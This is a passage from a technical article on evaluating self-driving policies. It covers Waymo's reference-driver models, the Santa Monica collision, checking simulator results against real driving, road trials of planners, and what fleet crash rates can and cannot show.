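Waymo combines the two approaches in its Collision Avoidance Testing programme. The tests cover emergencies that another road user starts, and Waymo runs them before it lets cars operate without a human driver in a new area. Kusano and colleagues collect scenes from human crashes and near-crashes, from Waymo's own test driving and from experts who know the system and the roads. The simulations use recorded or simulated sensor data, so the car can also fail by detecting something late. In 2022 the researchers checked the simulations on a test track. In a later version of the paper, they describe running the tests entirely in simulation.

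The reference driver is called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time comes from data on how people respond once a situation starts to differ from what they expected. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the response with the best outcome. This makes NIEON harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

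Waymo groups scenes by the type of conflict and the type of road user, and requires its system to achieve a result comparable to or better than NIEON's in each group. The system doesn't have to beat NIEON in every scene. Grouping prevents a good average from hiding a weakness. For example, suppose 90% of the scenes involve cars and 10% involve pedestrians. A system that prevents 95% of the car collisions and 60% of the pedestrian collisions prevents 91.5% overall. A reference driver that prevents 90% of the car collisions and 80% of the pedestrian collisions prevents only 89% overall, even though it is much safer around pedestrians.

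The programme does not weight scenes by how often they occur, so it does not estimate a crash rate. It also leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. Waymo chooses the scenes, groups them and sets the result required in each group.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with the Waymo Driver, Waymo's complete self-driving system, on reconstructed fatal crashes. The crashes came from ten years of records in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. NIEON and the Waymo Driver each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action.

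| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |
| Serious-injury risk remaining | 7% | 16% |

Scanlon and colleagues also report that the Waymo Driver reduced injury risk more than NIEON in every case, but the two must have tied in the ten conflicts where NIEON prevented the collision, since no risk was left to remove. The Waymo Driver's lead therefore comes from two conflicts in which it prevented a collision and NIEON did not. If the systems were equally good, the Waymo Driver would do better in both of those a quarter of the time by chance. The difference in injury risk is more informative because it also counts collisions that the systems made less severe.

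The choice of cases limits what the study can show. Scanlon and colleagues excluded crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and included only cases where the Waymo Driver entered a conflict. This leaves out crashes it avoided by driving more cautiously beforehand, so the study may understate its advantage. The study also covers only one area. It includes only crashes that someone else started, so it can't show how often the Waymo Driver causes a conflict itself.

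NIEON also starts each conflict at the same speed and position as the system under test, so the comparison isolates the quality of the emergency response. It can't detect poor anticipation, because if the Waymo Driver approaches a blind junction too fast, NIEON will too.

All four authors work at Waymo. The study came out in April 2026, but the 84% figure for NIEON already appears in the 2022 paper by Kusano and colleagues, so the results probably describe software that was more than three years old at publication.

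### ReD, a driver that changes its mind

NIEON models when a person reacts, but its manoeuvres are fixed. In June 2026, *Nature Communications* published a more complete model that Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology and calls ReD, for Reference Driver. Schumann and colleagues built it on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprising or unwanted outcomes. The model repeats five steps every 0.2 seconds:

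1. It observes the other vehicle through *looming*, the rate at which the vehicle's image grows in the driver's eye. For a vehicle of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, looming is roughly w × v/d². The model can't detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring lawful ones, such as staying in lane or giving way. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model stops favouring lawful paths and considers anything physically possible.
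3. It measures how far the expected result of its current plan falls short of the best possible result. This shortfall is the *surprise*, and the model adds it to a running total.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the model searches for a new plan that brakes, steers or does both. Otherwise it continues with the old one. The search tries a limited number of plans, because people have little time to think in an emergency.
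5. It carries out the first action of the plan. Moving between the accelerator and the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

The looming limit explains why people respond late to distant vehicles. For a car 1.72 metres wide, the model can detect a closing speed of 0.5 m/s at 20 metres, but only 4.5 m/s or more at 60 metres.

The running total follows the formula

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ

where εₜ is the surprise at step t, λ is a fixed scale and the threshold is 1. If each step adds 0.25, the model replans after four steps, or 0.8 seconds. If the danger is greater and each step adds 0.5, it replans after 0.4 seconds. Urgent situations therefore produce faster reactions without a separate rule.

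In one simulated run, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked. The model took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to detect the braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to change pedals.

### How closely ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted 13 of the model's settings by hand to fit human behaviour in two scenarios. They then tested the model on a third scenario with the same settings.

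| Scenario | Human data | What the model reproduced | Main differences or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Trends from earlier studies | Slower responses at longer gaps, and harder braking in more urgent cases | Too little human data to check when it chose to swerve |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 simulator drives for each of three paths | Which way people swerved, and when most of them crashed | Steered at least half a second later than people on the shallowest path |
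| A car turns into the lane at a junction (not used for fitting) | 26 simulator drives for each of two versions | Few crashes if the turning car had first stopped, many if it had not | Slightly fewer crashes than people in the harder version |

In the third scenario, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is good evidence that the model did not simply memorise the first two scenarios. The test was not completely blind, however, because the researchers programmed the relevant traffic rule into each scenario. Each scenario also involved only one other vehicle, which did not respond to the model's actions.

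Removing the gradual build-up of surprise made the model react much faster than people and avoid every crash in the harder junction test. But it usually crashed when an oncoming car strayed only partly into its lane, because it braked to a stop before it was clear which way to steer and then couldn't move aside. Faster reactions can therefore make a driver less safe if they lead the driver to commit early to the wrong manoeuvre.

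ReD's close match to human drivers is a problem for using it as a safety standard, because a regulator could reasonably expect a computer to do better than those drivers did. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6%, but also made it less human-like. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, but the evidence shows mainly that it behaves like the people in the simulator studies.

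### Why not learn the reference driver from logs?

A model trained on recorded driving could also serve as the reference driver. It can handle complicated roads and many vehicles, and it runs faster than ReD because it doesn't need to search for a plan. But the logs contain few emergencies, spread over many kinds of conflict, so a model can predict ordinary driving very accurately without having learned what a person does when an oncoming car crosses the centre line.

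Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a learned model that predicts vehicles' paths, in their oncoming-car scenario, and it did not match human behaviour well. They suggest this was because of its simple training objective and the lack of critical scenes in its data. They tested only one learned model in one scenario, so the result doesn't show that learned models in general will fail.

A cognitive model needs less crash data because it uses knowledge from other sources, such as laboratory measurements of what people can see. Its parts also have a clear meaning, so a reviewer can ask whether a 0.2-second pedal change is realistic. But somebody has to choose the parts and their settings, and small changes to the surprise scale or the collision penalty made ReD's fit to human behaviour much worse. Schumann and colleagues suggest using a learned model to predict what other road users might do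 and the cognitive model to select a response.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV. She had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that this was the second recorded contact between a Waymo car and a child.

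Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference matters for injuries.

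Waymo published the 14 mph figure without the calculation behind it. If the car and the modelled human braked equally hard, the human braked over only 37% of the distance that the car did. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Schumann and colleagues say that the published version of ReD lacks the perceptual limits needed for cases where a pedestrian steps into the road, so it would not be suitable for this calculation.

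The comparison also starts at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have approached more slowly. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it travels. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (289 − 36), which is enough to stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph. A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the place where the girl was hit, so a slightly slower approach could have prevented the collision.

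The official inquiries cover this earlier part of the event. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it would investigate whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also planned to examine whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits around schools. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but NTSB investigators placed the collision only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Their preliminary account of 3 March did not give a probable cause.

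Waymo's claim about the emergency response could be correct even if investigators conclude the car was going too fast. A reference driver that also chose its own approach speed would test both the car's speed and its emergency response. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks, but the three published comparisons with human data all begin when a conflict is about to develop.

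### Who sets the benchmark

These comparisons could be biased because Waymo built the car, the reference driver, the simulator and the collection of scenes, and also decides what counts as a pass. Even honest researchers can make choices that favour their own system, such as spending longer investigating scenes in which their car loses to the model than those in which it wins.

Waymo has responded by being open about the model. The ReD study passed peer review and has co-authors at Delft, and the researchers released the code and simulation data, so outsiders can run the model, change its settings and compare it with new human data. The licence allows this for research and teaching but not for commercial use, so a rival company could not freely use the code to approve its own cars. Waymo also says it is working with regulators and standards organisations to agree on how to use reference drivers.

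This answers only part of the objection. Peer review of ReD covers the model and its fit to human data, but not each later claim Waymo makes with it. To check such a claim, outsiders would also need the scenes and the car's response in each one. A more convincing test would have an independent body choose the scenes and set the pass mark before seeing any results. The policy and the reference driver would then drive each scene from the same starting point, and the reference driver would drive it again from the speed a careful driver would have chosen.

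## Checking simulated results on the road

A reference driver shows what a competent human could have done in a simulated emergency, but the comparison is only as accurate as the simulator. Before relying on simulated results, a developer has to check whether the policy behaves the same way in a real car. Few researchers publish such checks, and Yang and colleagues list limited real-vehicle evaluation among the main difficulties in judging refined policies.

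### Four parts of the gap

A simulator differs from the road in several ways, so if a car drives worse than its simulated results predicted, the developer can't tell from the size of the difference what to repair. Testing the parts separately makes the cause easier to find.

| Part | How a mismatch shows | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The policy plans differently from real and simulated images of the same scene | Give it both and compare the plans |
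| Vehicle dynamics and delay | The car weaves, overshoots or brakes late although its plan was sound | Replay recorded commands in the simulator, compare positions, and time each planning cycle on the car's computer |
| Other people's behaviour | Merges that work in simulation make real drivers brake hard or close the gap | Compare how soon and how hard real and simulated drivers respond to similar manoeuvres |
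| How often situations occur | Failure rates agree for each type of scene, but the overall rates do not | Count each type in road logs and reweight the simulated results |

Researchers can isolate the error from one part of a simulator by replacing that part and keeping the rest fixed. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a system with separate simulators for sensors, traffic and vehicle motion. The researchers first fed recorded output from the car's real perception software into the traffic and motion simulators. They then ran the same perception software on simulated images and used that output instead. The simulated car's drift from its real path changed little, so the images added little error. This comparison can't detect errors common to both runs.

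*RealEngine* (2025) tests the images more directly, by giving a planner real and simulated views of the same NAVSIM scenes. The relative difference between the scores was about 1%, but the calculation leaves out sequences that scored zero, which are the worst failures. The planner also started from recorded positions, where rendering is easiest.

A policy can also learn to rely on rendering faults that are absent from real images. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a simulator at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. The simulator shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, and the faults grow with the distance from the recorded position. A policy can therefore use the faults to estimate how far it has strayed and steer back without using the lane markings. The researchers added noise to limit the image network's output to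 roughly 700 bits of information.

*FlowSim* (2026) and *RAD-2* simulate the network's internal features instead of camera images. This removes rendering faults and saves computing time, but such a test can't show how the policy handles glare or a dirty lens. Rowe and colleagues treat the whole gap between simulation and the road as a perception problem, which leaves open whether real traffic behaves like the self-play traffic their policy learned from.

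Goff and colleagues varied the steering delay, wind and other effects on vehicle dynamics during training, so that the policy wouldn't depend on the car responding in one exact way. They also checked a second simulator, a network called a *world model* that generates the next camera image from the car's movement. When they commanded a half-metre drift to the side, another network measured a smaller drift in the generated images. A policy trained on such images could learn to overcorrect in a real car.

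Other people's behaviour is harder to check, because nobody can rerun a stretch of road with and without the automated car. The developer has to collect many similar events, such as merges into a two-second gap, and compare how the real and simulated drivers behind respond.

Even when the rest of the simulation is perfect, the mix of situations in the test set can change the measured failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of junction scenes and 0.1% of motorway scenes. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 1.05%. If a tenth of real scenes are junctions and the rest are motorway, the failure rate on the road is 0.29%. For the same reason, RAD-2's collision rate of 23.4% in 512 simulated clips is not a forecast for ordinary trips, since the researchers selected those clips for their high risk.

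### Delay in a full driving system

In *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning* (March 2026), Yun, Thompson and colleagues measured part of the gap between simulation and real driving that simpler simulators leave out. Their benchmark runs Diffusion Planner inside Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. Autoware's modules exchange messages and share a computer, and a planner of this kind typically has 100 milliseconds to produce each plan. nuPlan does not impose these limits.

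The original planner processed the scene again at every denoising step, which took 27.5 milliseconds each time, while the denoising itself took 2.3. With 11 passes through the network, the total was 11 × (27.5 + 2.3), or 328 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues changed the software to process the scene once and reuse the result, which cut the total to 27.5 + 11 × 2.3, or 53 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.6 metres in 328 milliseconds and 0.7 metres in 53. Both totals are for an ordinary processor. The original planner runs on a graphics processor, so the saving in a car would differ.

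The benchmark also lets developers trade accuracy for speed. When the researchers stopped a ten-step schedule after three steps, the eight-second plan ended 2.53 metres from where the full ten-step plan ended. With a schedule designed for three steps and a more accurate solver, the difference was 0.36 metres. These distances don't show which plan was safer, because they only measure how far each short schedule's plan was from the ten-step plan.

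In closed-loop simulation, the car completed an urban route in a virtual Tokyo district without a collision. The run lasted just over 600 planning cycles, about a minute at ten cycles a second. The run shows that the planner can keep up with the rest of the system, but a policy that crashes every few minutes could easily complete it too.

### Road trials of generative planners

*GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the more detailed road tests. The researchers trained a planner on 10 hours of human driving and installed it in a Jiyue car with its factory sensors and computer. The planner generates several trajectories, and a second network estimates the cost of each. In the adversarial version, this network takes the place of the discriminator. The researchers tested combinations of trajectory generators on a closed road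 first, then drove 30 kilometres on busy streets in Shanghai with safety drivers.

| Planner | Error 3 s ahead on recorded driving | Interventions | Kilometres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.92 m | Too frequent to complete the test | 0.31 |
| GAD, imitation only | 1.26 m | 11 | 2.72 |
| GAD, adversarial | 1.67 m | 7 | 4.28 |
| GAD, adversarial with safety layer | Not given | 4 | 7.50 |
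| Rule-based planner | Not given | 3 | 10.0 |

The paper labels the last column "MPI", which usually means miles per intervention, but the figures match 30 kilometres divided by the number of interventions.

Among the planners with an error figure, the one that predicted human paths most accurately drove worst. The comparison puts UniAD at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues switched off the optimisation step that normally corrects its plans. But of the two GAD versions, the one that predicted human paths more accurately also drove worse. In a separate closed-loop test, giving the imitation planner a target speed increased its prediction error from 0.56 to 0.63 metres but raised its pass rate from zero to 80% on straights and 75% in turns.

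The test is too short to rank the better planners. If the adversarial planner were equally good with and without the safety layer, a split at least as uneven as seven interventions to four would occur by chance more than half the time. Four interventions in 30 kilometres are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 3 to 28 kilometres per intervention. The types of intervention are more informative, because the adversarial planner needed three for collisions without the safety layer and none with it. The version with the layer also kept successive plans consistent, which may explain part of the improvement.

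Sun and colleagues also recorded jerk, sideways acceleration and steering changes. The rule-based planner was the smoothest of those that completed the test. The comparison included no human driver, so these figures describe comfort but not how human-like the driving was.

RAD-2 has much stronger simulated evidence, and its developers also drove it in complex city traffic. They report better perceived safety and smoothness on the road, but their main results include no distance or intervention count. In the feature-based simulator, the collision rate fell from 53.3% for ResAD, the best earlier planner there, to 23.4% for RAD-2. In a photorealistic simulator, it fell from 50.9% to 25.0%. But RAD-2 was trained in both simulators, so neither is an independent check. The weaker planners also ranked differently in the two simulators, although the scenes were different. TransFuser collided more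 often than ResAD in the first (56.3% against 53.3%) and less often in the second (43.5% against 50.9%).

In *DriveAnchor*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) report far more driving. Their planner runs on thousands of vehicles in dozens of cities for the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The fleet has covered millions of kilometres, 99% of them autonomously. That percentage measures distance, not how often humans took over. If each takeover lasted 100 metres, there would be one every 10 kilometres, but if each lasted 10 kilometres, there would be one every 1,000.

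The fleet figures also reflect the system's rule-based parts, not the learned planner alone. In the production version, a rule-based selector rejects candidates that fail checks for collisions and vehicle limits, and a rule-based planner takes over if none pass. The published road demonstrations used a different version, with six candidates and the selector but no fallback planner.

DriveAnchor's internal tests show how other components can hide the effect of a change in the policy. Training with a collision reward cut the share of candidate trajectories that hit something stationary within the first 40 points from 27.2% to 2.9%. But in 21,082 closed-loop cases, the same kind of training produced only 215 more passes overall, about 1% of cases, presumably because the selector had already been rejecting many of the bad candidates.

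### Pairing simulated and real drives

The trials above show whether a planner can drive on a road, but not how well a simulator predicts the result. Measuring that requires testing the same policies in simulation and on the road.

Goff and colleagues came close to checking simulated results on the road. They tested three steering policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that none of the policies had trained in, and released two of them to openpilot users. Openpilot requires constant supervision, and a conventional controller handled speed.

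| Policy | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Prediction error | Share of road distance with system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 | Not given |
| Trained in shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 | 48.1% |
| Trained in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 | 52.5% |

The road data cover 47,047 trips with the first released policy and 40,026 with the second, from 500 users over about two months. Both policies worked well enough for people to use them for around half of their driving distance. The two had performed almost identically in simulation, and the difference on the road was also small. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so the share of distance driven with it reflects the roads they used as well as how much they liked the policy. The study gives no rate of dangerous interventions.

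In *Sim2Val*, a 2025 study at NVIDIA, Luo, Yang and colleagues recreated real drives in a neural-rendering simulator under the same driving policy. In 138 paired scenes at intersections and 75 on bends, they measured the car's average distance from the lane centre and its smallest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between simulation and road was above 0.9 for both measures, and reached 0.995 for the smallest distance at intersections.

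A high correlation lets developers combine a few road tests with many simulated ones:

estimate = road average + β × (simulated average in extra scenes − simulated average in paired scenes)

The factor β depends on how strongly the road and simulated results are correlated. Suppose β is 1 and the smallest gap averages 10 metres in the paired road scenes and 11 metres in their simulated copies. If the gap averages 10.2 metres in the extra simulated scenes, the paired scenes were easier than usual, and the estimate falls from 10 to 9.2 metres. The simulator's one-metre overestimate cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

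Together, the 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated scenes gave as precise an estimate as 807 road scenes would have given alone. This is strong evidence that neural rendering can help estimate average behaviour. It doesn't extend to crashes, because Luo and colleagues studied averages, which they point out can miss rare dangerous events. The conditions were also favourable, because a policy that repeats its own recorded drive should stay near the original path, where the simulator has real images to work from. A good match isn't guaranteed in other settings. When the researchers applied the method to a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator was almost useless.

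A developer who wants to choose between policies also needs the simulator to rank them correctly. *SimFoundry* (2026), a robotics study, reports both correlation and *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this second measure takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps over all policies.

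| Policy | Success on the road | Success in simulation | Largest ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 5 points |
| B | 85% | 85% | 5 points |
| C | 60% | 50% | 0 |

In this invented example, the correlation is 0.96 and the average ranking error is 3.3 points, but a developer who relied on the simulator would still release B instead of A. This mistake would matter much more if the real difference between A and B were 25 points.

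### How many miles a claim needs

Paired scenes can't establish a rate for events as rare as deaths. If such events happen independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≤ 3/n

American roads have had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in recent years. A fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take five years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two would raise it to about 525 million.

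A fleet whose true death rate was half the human one would have a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death, so failing this test would not show that the fleet was as dangerous as human drivers.

Testing the rate of common crashes takes far less driving. At the human rate used in the comparison below, 4.06 reported crashes per million miles, about 740,000 miles without a crash would be enough. If a quarter of those crashes injured someone, the human injury-crash rate would be about 1 per million miles, and the test would take 3 million miles without an injury crash.

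The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same, so a developer can't simply pool all of a fleet's miles if the fleet starts on quiet streets and later adds motorways, or if the developer replaces its driving policy every few months. Miles driven by an earlier version of the policy are still useful evidence, but the developer has to argue that the change did not make the car more dangerous.

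### What fleet crash rates show

The latest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles, and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

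| Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 40% lower |

Auto24's *Робот за кермом виявився безпечнішим за людину* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on the study, reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes.

Chance is unlikely to explain the main result. The rate of 1.28 implies about 64 crashes, and random variation in that number would put the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. This range doesn't account for differences in how people and companies report crashes, which are a larger source of doubt.

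Companies that run driverless cars must report many minor contacts that a motorist would never report to the police. The IIHS researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They classed 22% of incidents involving highly automated vehicles as reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's count of these incidents would have to be 3.2 times as high to erase its advantage over human drivers. If the 22% also held for Waymo's driverless cars, about 70% of their incidents would have to be reportable, so a few wrong judgements would not change the conclusion. Human drivers also fail to report some crashes that they should, so Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is.

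Cars in the same city can still differ in the streets they use and the times of day they drive, and Waymo supplied its own mileage. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the driverless vehicles they studied. They warn that reading every crash description will become impossible as fleets grow, and call for better national data on crashes and mileage.

The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 0.6 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars caused none over that distance, the upper bound on their rate would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate.

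Fleet results also can't validate imitation learning by itself, because a crash rate reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, safety checks, choice of roads and any remote staff. In DriveAnchor, for example, a selector and a fallback planner come between the learned policy and the car's controls. In the Shanghai test, the planner with the fewest interventions was rule-based, so good driving on the road isn't evidence of a good learned policy unless the developer shows what each component contributed. A direct test would change only the policy and keep the car, routes and safety checks the same.

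### Effects on nearby drivers

An automated car can contribute to crashes that it isn't involved in. If it brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash may never appear in the fleet's own figures. A full comparison would therefore also include crashes and near misses among the surrounding vehicles.

The IIHS found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because cautious cars might be expected to get hit from behind more often. The reduction was much larger, at 91%, for crashes in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle ahead. That makes sense, since software can control its own following distance but has less influence over the driver behind.

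Nearby people may also change how they drive. Simulations of mixed traffic usually rule out such changes by giving human drivers fixed settings, according to *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026). The November study put people in a driving simulator among automated trucks to separate two explanations for a change in their safety margins. People might follow any given vehicle differently once automated trucks are common, which would mean that automation had changed their habits, or they might drive as before but be following different vehicles.

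If drivers learn that an automated car always yields, they may start to cut in front of it. A policy trained in simulation would then meet traffic that differs from the traffic recorded before its release. Developers can check for this by measuring how closely people follow and cut in front of the automated car, comparing that with human-driven cars on the same road, and repeating the comparison several months later.

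### Releasing a policy in stages

A staged release exposes the policy to one new aspect of real-world driving at a time. Before each stage begins, the developer should write down what result would stop it, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

In *shadow mode*, the policy runs in a car and makes plans while a human or an older system drives. This tests the policy with real sensor data, the timing of the car's computer, and situations as often as they occur on the road. But because the policy's plans don't affect the car, the test is open-loop and can't reveal compounding errors.

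*Supervised driving* adds the car's real dynamics and other people's responses. It should begin on a closed road, as the Shanghai test did. After each takeover, the developer can simulate what would have happened without it, since a cautious safety driver will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. The developer can also rerun every supervised route in the simulator and check whether the results agree. Human-likeness should be tested at this stage too, by having human drivers cover the same routes and comparing their headway, acceleration and lane changes with the policy's.

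Driverless operation can then start in a limited area, with roads, speeds and weather that the earlier stages covered. Human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about one every 250,000 miles on average. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have four or more crashes in that distance just 2% of the time, so a fourth crash would be a good reason to stop.

| Stage | Results that should stop it |
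|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The planner misses its deadlines, or plans a path through a road user that the sensors had detected |
| Supervised driving | The car loses control, a driver has to prevent a collision that the simulator cannot reproduce, or the safety layer intervenes more and more often |
| Limited area | The car causes an injury, the number of crashes passes the limit set in advance, or nearby drivers brake hard more often than they do around human-driven cars |

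After a stop, the developer should reproduce the failure in simulation before changing the policy. If the simulator can't reproduce it, the developer should fix the simulator first, because otherwise simulation can't be used to check whether the change worked. The revised policy then goes back to shadow mode, even if the change looks small.
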